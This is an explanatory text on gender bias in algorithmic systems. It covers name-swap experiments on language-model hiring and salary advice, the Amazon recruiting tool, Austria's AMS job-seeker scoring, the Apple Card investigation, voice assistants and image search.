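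Recommendations also affect the data behind later recommendations. Take an imaginary music service on which 30% of the songs people play are by women. People choose half of their songs themselves, and women always make 30% of those. The other half come from recommendations, in which women get only two thirds of their share of the previous month's plays. If s is women's share this month, their share next month is

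next s = ½ × 30% + ½ × ⅔ × s.

Women's share starts at 30%, falls to 25% after one month and 23.3% after two, and settles at 22.5%. It would stay at 30% if the service recommended women in exact proportion to their plays, and would fall towards zero if listeners never chose for themselves. In this example, the size of the loss depends on both how skewed the recommendations are and how much people rely on them.

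If a platform rarely shows adverts for mechanics' jobs to women, it collects little evidence about which women would click, so its prediction that few will goes largely untested. As one remedy for job and housing adverts, Ali and colleagues suggest switching off the predictions and showing the adverts to a random sample of the advertiser's chosen audience. This would also reveal how many women had been interested, though employers would probably pay more for each application.

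## Experiments that change only a person's stated gender

Imana and colleagues compared two similar delivery jobs because they could not show Facebook the same person first as a woman and then as a man. Researchers can do this with a language model by giving it the same CV twice, once under the name Anna and once under the name Daniel. If Anna keeps getting lower scores, her name must be the reason. Most of these experiments concern hiring, and their results conflict.

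### The gap

In correspondence experiments on human employers, researchers randomly put a woman's or a man's name on each application and count the invitations to interview. The gender gap is the share of women invited minus the share of men invited. An employer would notice two copies of the same CV, so each employer sees only one version, and researchers need many vacancies to average out the differences between employers.

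A language model normally starts a new chat without any memory of the last one, so it can score both versions. The gap is then

gap = average of (score as a woman − score as a man).

Suppose a model scores three applications 82, 75 and 90 under a woman's name, and 80, 76 and 88 under a man's. The differences are +2, −1 and +2, so the average gap is one point in women's favour. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers usually repeat the test many times.

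Researchers need to assume only that Anna's CV deserves the same score as Daniel's if every other word is identical. As with Imana's paired adverts, they don't have to decide what share of engineers should be women.

In experiments like these, human judges have often favored men. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites experiments in which women got fewer callbacks than men with equivalent résumés, and in which people rated female students as less competent than male students with identical ones. Several studies found the opposite bias in AI models, although models trained on human writing might well have shown the same bias as people.

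### Results that favour women

Gaebler and colleagues gave language models applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and varied the names. The models modestly favoured women, according to the literature review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan.

In a much larger experiment, An and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. As they explain in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men, even when qualifications were identical. They estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of getting a job by one to three percentage points.

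In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, David Rozado gave each of 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a woman's first name and one with a man's, and asked it to pick the better candidate. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that a stronger CV would help both sexes equally. Across 70 professions, the models picked the woman about 57% of the time, and nearly all of them favored women. Most also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, which suggests that many of their choices had little basis.

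The gap almost disappeared when the models scored one CV at a time. A forced choice can make a tiny preference look large. A model with a very slight bias towards women may give two CVs the same score, 8 out of 10, yet pick the woman's every time it has to choose between them. Rozado's 57% therefore doesn't mean that a woman has a large advantage when one of these models scores her CV on its own.

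JobFair, a 2024 benchmark, tested ten models on résumés in healthcare, finance and construction. Seven were significantly biased against men in at least one of these industries, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against men in all three. Researchers suspect that post-training overcorrected the models, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) links this explanation to JobFair's results. The explanation also fits the title of Wang, Shen and Thaler's study of 29 models, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026).

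Together, these results are the strongest evidence so far against Adam's expectation that AI's mistakes about people would favour those who already had power. They are unlikely to be just a quirk of one company's model or one research group's prompt.

### Results that favour men

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested résumé screening with models that turn a whole document into a list of numbers, much as a word embedding does for a word, rather than with a chatbot asked for a verdict. The program compares each résumé's numbers with those of the job description and ranks the closest résumés first. In an article for Brookings, they report using over 550 job descriptions in nine occupations and 550 résumés, each given 80 different names, for a total of about 44,000 named résumés.

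The 27 tests covered each combination of three models and nine occupations. Men's names came out ahead in 14 tests (51.9%) and women's names in 3 (11.1%), with no significant difference in the other 10. These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so 11.1% is not the rate at which the programs picked women. A group of names could come out ahead by only a small margin.

All three models were also built on the same base model, Mistral 7B, so they may have inherited the same bias. The study shows that résumé retrieval can favour men, but it provides little evidence about how common the problem is.

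These results differ from An's on women but agree on race, with both studies finding Black men at a disadvantage. Wilson told the University of Washington (2024) that the team had found a "unique harm against Black men" that was not necessarily visible from race or gender alone. Comparing all men with all women can miss this harm, because a model can favour men on average and still rank some men near the bottom.

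Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested six small open models on 332,044 real job postings from India, asking whether a woman or an equally qualified man should get a callback. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools 'Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles'* gives the resulting wage gap between the jobs for which each model recommended women and those for which it recommended men. The researchers measured the gap in log points. A penalty of x log points means that women's wages are e^(−x/100) times men's.

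| Model family | Log points | Wages in the jobs recommended for women |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | about −9 | 9% lower |
| Llama 3.1 | about −9 | 9% lower |
| Qwen | about −14 | 13% lower |
| Gemma | about −65 | 48% lower |
| Ministral | about −84 | 57% lower |
| Llama 3 | about +15 | 16% higher |

Two versions of Meta's Llama differ even in the direction of their bias, so it is too broad to say that open models favour men. Unlike most of the others, the study considers which jobs women were recommended for as well as how often. This matters because a model could recommend as many women as men for callbacks but steer the women towards the worst-paid jobs.

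The wording of job postings may be part of the cause. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that the recommendations closely followed gender stereotypes in the postings' language. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes a similar result by Sivakaminathan and Musi, in which postings in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced that framing when it judged candidates.

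### A gap that changes sides

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, may explain part of the conflict. A team at Bocconi University in Milan used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3 to write 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations. They varied the job seeker's gender, then had models score the candidates and suggest salaries.

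Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women make up at most 10% of the workforce, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the paper. In occupations where women make up more than 80% of the workforce, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. Across all the occupations, the gap was close to zero.

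Suppose men average 80 points both as roofers and as nurses. Women would average 2.7% less as roofers (77.84) and 2.7% more as nurses (82.16). Their average over the two jobs would be 80, the same as men's, even though women and men are scored differently in each job.

The average also depends on which jobs a researcher happens to test. If m is the share of male-dominated jobs in the sample and the rest are female-dominated, then

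average gap = m × (−2.7%) + (1 − m) × (+2.7%).

| Jobs in the sample | Average gap for women |
|---|---|
| 8 male-dominated, 2 female-dominated | −1.62% |
| 5 of each | 0 |
| 2 male-dominated, 8 female-dominated | +1.62% |

So two teams could test the same model and report opposite biases without either making a mistake. Real samples also include mixed occupations, which would presumably pull the average closer to zero.

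Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, said in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. His explanation fits some of those studies well, including the one by Gaebler and colleagues, which used applications for teaching jobs. Most American schoolteachers are women, so a model that favours whichever sex is more common in a job would have favoured women there. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also found lower callback rates for women in male-dominated occupations and higher ones in female-associated occupations.

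The same pattern appeared in Mexico. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated over 14,000 CVs for six kinds of job and changed only the candidate's name and reported gender. Women's CVs for truck driving scored higher when relabelled as men's, and men's CVs for nursing and primary school teaching scored higher when relabelled as women's. But women also had the advantage for chief financial officer, which is not traditionally a women's job.

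Cancellation can't explain everything, though. GPT-4o was biased against men in every industry JobFair tested, including construction, and Rozado's models preferred women across a wide range of professions. If those models had favoured the usual sex for each job, they would have preferred men for construction jobs. The age of the models may matter, since the Bocconi team tested newer ones than JobFair did, and so may the task, since Rozado had models compare a woman and a man side by side. Researchers could test both explanations by giving old and new models both tasks for the same list of jobs.

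The Bocconi project's results seem to have changed over time. Elass (2024) registered the plan in May 2024 under the title *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, with 45,000 CVs and three conditions, in which the model was told that the job seeker was a woman, told that the job seeker was a man, or told nothing about gender. In a seminar abstract that December, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that leading models "discriminate against women". Gauthier's CV lists what appears to be an earlier version of the paper, with a title stating that language models disadvantage women job seekers. The published paper reports a more cautious finding of almost no average gap. None of the six models it tested was available at the time of the seminar, so the difference may be due more to changes in the models than to a change in the researchers' opinion.

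### From a lower score to a lost interview

Even a difference of 2.7% can matter when an employer uses a cut-off. If everyone who scores at least 80 gets an interview, taking two points off a woman's score denies her an interview if she would have scored 81, but makes no difference if she would have scored 70 or 95. The share of women who lose out depends on how many would have scored just above the cut-off.

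The Bocconi team simulated this first stage of selection. In occupations with less than 10% women, a female candidate's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. For every thousand female candidates, that means 48 fewer would get through than at the men's rate. However, the researchers set the rules of the simulation, and a real employer might choose a different cut-off or have a person read the borderline cases.

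Carrasco Farré compares AI to a mirror of the labour market because it penalises whichever gender is in the minority. The comparison describes the pattern fairly, but it is a weak justification for it.

Adam expected the harm to fall on people lower in the hierarchy, but here a man who applies to be a nurse is marked down about as much as a woman who applies to be a roofer. A tool that worked like this would help keep women and men in separate occupations. Whether it would also keep women in worse-paid ones depends on the wages in those occupations, which the scores don't measure.

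Averages can hide gaps in data on real applicants too. Fortune (2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring algorithms from Pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants through games. In the study, which concerned race rather than gender, combining results across positions hid gaps that were visible in single positions. Carrasco Farré wants auditors to check hiring systems one occupation at a time, since a system that penalised women in one trade and men in another would pass an audit of the average. He says an AI can seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That is probably an overstatement, because the gap seems likely to be small in occupations with a fairly even mix of men and women.

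### Who writes the résumé

In the Bocconi experiment, unlike an ordinary correspondence experiment, the models also wrote the résumés. Antipov reports that the résumés written for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to guess from the remaining words whether the model had written each résumé for a woman or a man. The program was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing if the groups were the same size.

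The 81% figure concerns text that models wrote for an assigned gender, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out. It doesn't mean an employer could identify the gender of 81% of real applicants from their wording.

The team then separated the effect of the wording from that of the stated gender. Some models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, but the wording the models had generated earlier also affected the scores. A woman who used AI to write her application for a male-dominated job could therefore be disadvantaged twice, first by the description of her work and then by the scoring.

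This doesn't happen in every setting. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) examined German résumés written by several families of models and found that women's and men's résumés were of similar length. They also contained similar numbers of "agentic" words, which concern ambition and assertiveness, and "communal" words, which concern warmth and cooperation. A program that considers all the words together might have found a difference that these counts missed. German résumés may also leave less room for praise.

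Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates under 35. The suggested jobs did not differ significantly between women and men, but the adjectives GPT-5 used to describe the graduates did. With only 24 profiles, the test could easily have missed a difference in jobs as small as the one the Bocconi team found.

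In the Bocconi experiment, giving the model detailed information about a candidate's education and experience made women's and men's résumés more alike, presumably because the model had less to invent. It did not remove the bias in scoring. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a CV would still benefit from supplying these details and checking that the result describes their achievements, not just how pleasant they are to work with.

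### Asking the model to be fair

The Bocconi team tried to correct the bias by telling the models in the prompt to be gender-neutral, but this changed almost nothing. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation, according to Carrasco Farré.

After a 20% increase, a woman who would have scored 77.84 as a roofer, against 80 for a man, would score over 93. The instruction would replace a small disadvantage with an advantage several times as large, and it would add to the advantage women already had as nurses. Carrasco Farré says that, in his experience, many companies rely on instructions of this kind.

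One possible reason for the difference is that following "be neutral" requires a model to estimate how far its usual score is from neutral, and following "favour women" does not. An employer could instead remove names and pronouns before scoring, but the remaining wording in these résumés still revealed the applicant's gender most of the time.

### Advice on pay

The evidence on pay more consistently shows lower recommendations for women. When the Bocconi team stated the job seeker's gender, the models recommended on average 1.6% less pay for women than for comparable men, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide. Carrasco Farré notes that 1.6% is far below the actual gap between women's and men's pay.

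Gerszberg and colleagues had already found that the older models they tested preferred to hire women but mostly offered them lower salaries than men. Their test used 120 résumés from 24 fields, including teaching and aviation. The models may have learned from their training text both that women make good employees and that they earn less. Even if the pay statistic is true, reproducing it in a salary recommendation is unfair, because the recommendation is supposed to reflect what the individual candidate's work is worth.

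In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), researchers at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed AI answers to 86,000 requests from job applicants for advice on negotiating an offer. In the first 6,000 requests, the user stated their gender and was a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant, aged 35 or 45. The recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men, and was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age.

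The other 80,000 requests went to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and indicated gender only through a first name and pronouns. All four models recommended more money for men. The difference averaged $5,820 and ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Each model answered 20,000 requests, so leaving Claude out reduces the average to roughly $2,450, close to the figure from the first study. Born and colleagues emphasise the consistent direction of the difference more than the average.

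The models also recommended a wider range of salaries to men. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as the models giving men more room to negotiate, although the ranges might be wider only because the targets were higher.

The more original part of the study looks at what else the models advise people to ask for. In the first set of answers, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the second set, the models ranked 25 terms of employment by importance. The odds of ranking remote or hybrid work as more important were 2.32 times as high for women as for men, which would turn a 50% chance into about 70%. For company shares, the odds were 0.61 times as high for women as for men, which would turn a 50% chance into about 38%.

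Born and colleagues then had 500 American adults rate how closely each term fits the role of breadwinner or caregiver. The more closely people linked a term to caregiving, the lower the models tended to rank it for men (a strong correlation of −0.71). None of the prompts had mentioned children or family circumstances.

Nothing in the request indicated that this woman wanted flexible hours, although many women do, and advice that suits most of them has some value. A man who hoped for parental leave also got worse advice. But the advice put women at a greater disadvantage, because the models recommended shares, relocation and promotion more to men, and these tend to raise a person's later income. This pattern does not simply reverse from one occupation to the next, so it supports Adam's fourth claim better than anything in the hiring scores. However, the people were invented, so the results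 do not show how the advice would affect a real negotiation.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, an earlier test of ChatGPT, found a less regular pattern. It varied the pronouns in prompts written as if by the new employee or by the employer. Some combinations of model and prompt showed little or no difference between pronouns, and others showed a substantial one. In the Bocconi study, when names replaced the explicit statement of gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them.

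### Summaries of care needs

The same method works outside employment. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested how models summarise the notes that English social workers write about older people who may need care. Some councils already use AI to summarise such notes. In a study published in August 2025, Rickman took real notes on 617 people, made a second version with each person's gender changed, and had several models summarise both.

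Meta's Llama 3 treated the two versions alike, but Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often in its summaries for men, and gave less emphasis to women's health problems. One summary described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility. With only the gender changed, the summary described a woman who was independent despite her limitations.

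This matters because councils base the amount of care they provide on need, and a social worker with many cases may read only the summary. The notes are also real, unlike most of the CVs in hiring experiments. But Rickman did not observe any decisions about care, and both models date from 2024. Llama and Gemma differed enough that a council could avoid much of the problem by testing models before choosing one.

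### What a name signals

A name suggests a person's race, class, age and nationality as well as their gender. If a researcher compares a woman's name that was popular in the 1950s with a man's name from the 1990s, some of the gap in results may come from age. Researchers usually deal with this by using many names and matching them. Born and colleagues kept race constant by using only stereotypically white names, so their results may not hold for Black or Hispanic women.

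Stating the gender removes the ambiguity but makes the prompt less natural, because few American applicants write "female" on a CV. A model might also detect a test of bias and answer more carefully. Pronouns have a similar problem. In the earlier test of ChatGPT's salary advice, the employee's version of the prompt declared the user's pronouns, which may indicate the user's politics or workplace as well as their gender.

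Holding every other word constant can also distort the result, because women and men tend to describe themselves differently and employers may react to the combination of name and wording. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that women who use less feminine language in their cover letters are less likely to get male-dominated jobs. If a researcher puts a woman's name on a CV written by a man, the model may be responding partly to that mismatch. A CV written by a woman might do better or worse, so the gap in an experiment may differ from the gap women face.

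### What happens to real applicants

None of these hiring experiments observed real hiring decisions. The researchers wrote the prompts, and the models usually worked alone. A company's recruitment software may use a different model, hide names, apply fixed requirements first or leave the decision to a manager, who may have biases of their own. A gap found in GPT 5.4 with a certain prompt, however accurately measured, may therefore not appear in a company's hiring. Documents from companies and courts, such as those on Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, provide a different kind of evidence.

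The experiments also treat each application separately, although one system may assess the same person many times. Pymetrics stores an applicant's scores for up to 330 days and reuses them for other employers. Fortune reports that 4% of people who applied to ten positions screened by its algorithms were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected if each employer had decided independently. If employers all use the same model, a woman it undervalues may face the same small penalty every time she applies, whereas separate decisions would give her a new chance with each employer.

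## Case reports and official investigations

Journalists and regulators can document what happened with a system that a company or public agency built. One well-documented case proves that something can happen, but not how often it does, because cases come to light through leaks, complaints and campaigns.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon began building programs to automate its search for staff. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that a team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for particular jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and the tool gave each candidate one to five stars.

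By 2015 Amazon had realised that its résumé-screening tool was not rating women and men alike for software jobs and other technical posts. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

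An imbalance in the data is not always enough to make a hiring tool penalize women, though the usual explanation is that this tool copied the imbalance in its data. Suppose a company receives 900 résumés from men and 100 from women, and hires a tenth of each group. Marking down the word "women's" would not help a program predict who gets hired, even though nine in ten of the people hired are men. It would help if the company hired women at a lower rate. A program that scores résumés by their resemblance to past ones might mark the word down simply because it is rare. Dastin doesn't specify what the team trained the models to predict, so the case does not prove that Amazon's earlier recruiters had discriminated.

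Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models could still find other ways to discriminate. In the Bocconi experiment, the wording of AI-written résumés usually revealed the applicant's gender, which suggests this concern was justified.

Dastin's whole account rests on five unnamed sources. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The sources said recruiters looked at these recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Both versions could be true, because part of the plan was to search the web for people worth approaching, which is different from evaluating applicants. Dastin does not say how large the penalty was or identify any woman who lost a job because of it.

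The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random, so Amazon might well have abandoned it even if it had treated women fairly. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Nothing in the article suggests that the engineers thought women made worse programmers, and the old résumés explain the bias against women better, so the case gives little support to Adam's claim that the builders' outlook enters the system.

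### The Austrian employment service's scores

Far more is known about a model that the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, commissioned to estimate unemployed people's chances of finding work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published one of its equations. It estimates the chance that a newly unemployed person will work for at least 90 days in the next seven months. The equation adds up points for the person's characteristics and converts the total, x, into a probability:

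chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Everyone starts with 0.10 points, which corresponds to a 52% chance. Being a woman takes off 0.14 points. Having care duties takes off another 0.15, but only for women.

The table shows the score calculation for three Austrian citizens in their thirties who completed an apprenticeship. All three did service work, live in a district with a good labour market, and were employed for most of the past four years, with one short spell of unemployment. That earlier unemployment raises the score, perhaps because people in seasonal work often go back to it.

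| | Man | Woman without care duties | Woman with care duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Aged 30–49 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| One earlier spell of unemployment | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Woman | 0 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Care duties | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Chance of work | 71% | 68% | 65% |

The man's score would be the same if he were bringing up three children alone.

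The AMS put people with a chance above 66% in a high group, people with a chance below 25% on a separate two-year forecast in a low group, and everyone else in a middle group. It planned to spend most on the middle group because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the other two. In this example, the man and the woman without care duties are in the high group and the woman with care duties is in the middle group, so her lower score would have entitled her to more help.

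A deduction could also do the opposite, by moving a woman with poor prospects from the middle group to the low one. Nobody can calculate this from the published equation, because the low group depends on the two-year forecast. The AMS used 96 versions of the model, for different forecasts, groups of people and lengths of unemployment.

In *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, the AMS defended the model. It said that care duties had affected only women's employment in its data, and that women gained points in the versions for people who had been out of work a long time. As a result, women were overrepresented in the middle group and underrepresented in the other two, especially the high one. The ombud had also asked why the starting value described young Austrian men. The AMS replied that the choice made no difference,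 which is correct. If the starting value described women, it would be −0.04, men would gain 0.14, and every score would be the same.

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) challenged the AMS's argument that the model merely captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If the AMS gives people in the low group less support, fewer of them may find work, and the next version of the model will learn from those results. This is a good argument about the low group, but it is weaker for women as a whole if, as the AMS said, they were underrepresented in that group. It could still apply to some women, such as older women in poor health.

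A later test, reported in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, found that the model would misclassify more than 30% of job seekers and tended to put women in the high group by mistake. Women could therefore have missed out on support because the model overestimated their job prospects, although public criticism had been about the points it deducted from their scores. Deleting the 0.14 deduction would have raised women's scores and might have made this problem worse. The AMS had claimed an accuracy of at least 80%, but that figure covered only people in the high and low groups.

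In April 2019 the AMS said it had scored job seekers but had not yet treated anyone differently because of a score. It planned to introduce the system nationwide in 2021. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, mainly on the grounds that it lacked a proper legal basis and amounted to automated decision-making.

The AMS won its first appeal that December, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The authority then took the case to the country's highest administrative court. The authority argued that the internal guidelines giving advisers the final decision were not binding, so an adviser might sometimes rely on the score alone (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). The court ordered a new hearing. On 1 September 2025 the lower court annulled the ban, finding that advisers always interviewed the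 job seeker first and could correct the score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

The AMS won the case, but its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the system. The agency had to delete everything in 2020 and lost nearly all of the €2.5 million it had spent (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). The dispute was about data protection, so the ruling does not settle whether deducting points for being a woman is sex discrimination.

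### The Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur, whom Banking Dive identifies as David Heinemeier Hansson, wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders then said that he, too, had received much better terms than his wife. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

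The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. It looked for intentional discrimination and for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), it found no unlawful discrimination of either kind, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

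The regulator also had the bank explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. Many of these people believed that couples who share their finances are entitled to the same terms, but lenders assess each applicant separately. The spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

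The regulator's statistical analysis is much better evidence than the tweets, because it covers all kinds of applicants and takes their credit records into account. But the regulator published no figures from it, so readers can't see how small any remaining gap was. The analysis also compared women with men who had similar records, so it misses any disadvantage already in those records.

Suppose a bank offers $10,000 to everyone with a high credit score and $2,000 to everyone else, and 60% of men but only 40% of women have a high score. The average limit is $6,800 for men and $5,200 for women, even though a woman and a man with the same score get the same offer. The regulator would find no discrimination by this bank, but it acknowledged that credit scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality" even when it is legal.

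One way to test whether such scores are fair to women is to check whether women repay more reliably than their scores predict. The Gender Equity Policy Institute cites such evidence against an online lender, but the New York report contains no such test. The accusation that the Apple Card's software treated women worse than equally qualified men was not substantiated. It remains unknown whether women received lower credit limits on average.

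The accusation was more believable because customer service staff could not explain the decisions, and the law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit altogether. Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints.

### Which cases become public

The complaints about the Apple Card were not representative of its customers, because couples had no reason to accuse Apple of sexism if the wife's limit was equal to or higher than her husband's. Almost everyone who complained to the regulator did so because earlier applications had led them to expect better terms.

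News coverage is similarly selective. Newspapers rarely report on a hiring program that treats women and men alike, because it is not newsworthy. Five published failures could come from ten systems or from ten thousand, and readers cannot tell which from the articles.

Many failures also stay hidden. Companies have little reason to announce them, and Amazon's became public only because people who knew about the project spoke to Dastin, a reporter. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, and other critics told him that suing over automated hiring could be very difficult, because applicants might never know that an employer had used it. Published cases can therefore make failures seem more common than they are, even if most failures are never published.

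Official investigations avoid some of this when the investigators can demand complete records, as New York's did. They can also put the burden of proof on the company, as the 2025 Dutch ruling on Facebook's job adverts did. But regulators usually start with a complaint, so their choice of cases is not random either.

### Voice assistants

UNESCO's 2019 report on voice assistants, *I'd Blush If I Could*, took its title from the reply Apple's Siri gave to users who called it a bitch. HuffPost UK's *People Are Asking Alexa Depressingly Sexist Questions* reports that Siri gave this reply from 2011 until April 2019, when it changed to "I don't know how to respond to that". Amazon's Alexa thanked users for their feedback when they called it a slut. The Next Web (2019) reports that Google Assistant answered "You're hot" with a remark about the temperature of its data centres. In a 2017 test by the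 news site Quartz, four leading assistants mostly brushed off verbal harassment playfully or responded positively.

The evidence for these replies is stronger than the evidence about Amazon's recruiting tool, because anyone with the right device could check them. The replies also resemble a gender hierarchy more closely than a picture of a female nurse does, because the assistant has a woman's voice, takes orders and doesn't object to insults. Hearing such exchanges every day might affect how people treat women, but a list of replies can't establish that.

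UNESCO's explanation was that hardly any women worked in the technical teams that built the assistants (UN News' *Are robots sexist?*). This is plausible and very close to Adam's claim about builders, but the shortage of women does not prove that it caused the replies. A proper test would compare assistants from teams with different shares of women. There is also a commercial explanation for the voices. According to Stanford's Gendered Innovations project, the usual justification is that users prefer female voices, especially when they want help. An all-female team might have chosen the same voice if it expected that voice to sell more devices.

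The reply about blushing is better evidence for Adam's claim than the voice is. It was a scripted line, much like an entry in Cyc, so somebody must have thought it a suitable answer.

UNESCO wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore "genderless" voices (MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*). In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female Siri by default and began asking them to choose a voice. OpenAI also offered several voices when it added speech to ChatGPT in 2023. Under this approach, most assistants will still sound like women if most users prefer a woman's voice.

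## Whether biased systems change what people think and do

Most research on AI bias examines only the systems' output, but some experiments have measured how the bias affects people. Other experiments test whether people treat a machine worse when it seems to be a woman.

### "Person" in 52 countries

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), the psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio first asked whether Google shows more men in countries where women are worse off. They searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, using connections that made their computer appear to be there. They counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures from each search and compared the results with the Global Gender Gap Index, which scores countries on women's position in work, education, health and politics.

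Search results showed more men in more unequal countries, with a correlation of 0.47. Three months later, Vlasceanu and Amodio repeated the search in 52 countries and found a correlation of 0.50, so inequality accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium.

A correlation between countries can't show that inequality caused the difference. Countries that share a language probably also share many web pages, so the 52 results are not fully independent. The scores were also rather unstable, with a correlation of 0.60 between the first and second scores for the 30 countries in both rounds. A country's gender relations hardly change in the three months between rounds, so much of each score must reflect something else.

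### Perukers and chandlers

Vlasceanu and Amodio then tested whether such results affect people. They recruited 130 Americans and chose four jobs that few Americans know about: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (wig maker). Each participant saw a page of pictures for each job. Men made up 90% of the people shown for some jobs, as in the Hungarian results for "person", and half for others. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job and to be hired for it, and chose between a male and a female candidate.

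| Answer after seeing the page | 90% men | 50% men |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is more likely to do this job | 31% | 58% |
| A woman is more likely to be hired | 27% | 56% |
| Chose the female candidate | 39% | 64% |

The first row is from the paper, and the other two are calculated from its test statistics. A gap of 25 percentage points in hiring choices is very large for the effect of a single page of pictures.

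However, participants had assumed from the start that men were more likely to hold each of the four jobs, and the page showing 90% men barely changed that assumption. The balanced page shifted them past neutral to a preference for women. This experiment is therefore better evidence that balanced results can undo an assumption than that skewed results create one.

A follow-up with 137 people did find that a page with 90% men shifted beliefs further towards men, although a page with 70% women shifted them about three times as far towards women. In another follow-up, with 128 people, participants were about 33 points more likely to hire a woman after seeing mostly women than after seeing mostly men.

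The effects would probably be much smaller in real recruitment. People who have never heard of a peruker have only the pictures to go on, whereas for familiar jobs Kay and colleagues found a shift of about seven points at most, and Guilbeault and colleagues found a similarly modest one. Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants answered straight after seeing the pictures, when the purpose of the study may have been fairly obvious. They chose between two photographs and did not actually hire anyone. The researchers did not report testing whether the effect lasted.

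*Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender bias in image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice that results are biased, so they may be less able to guard against the bias.

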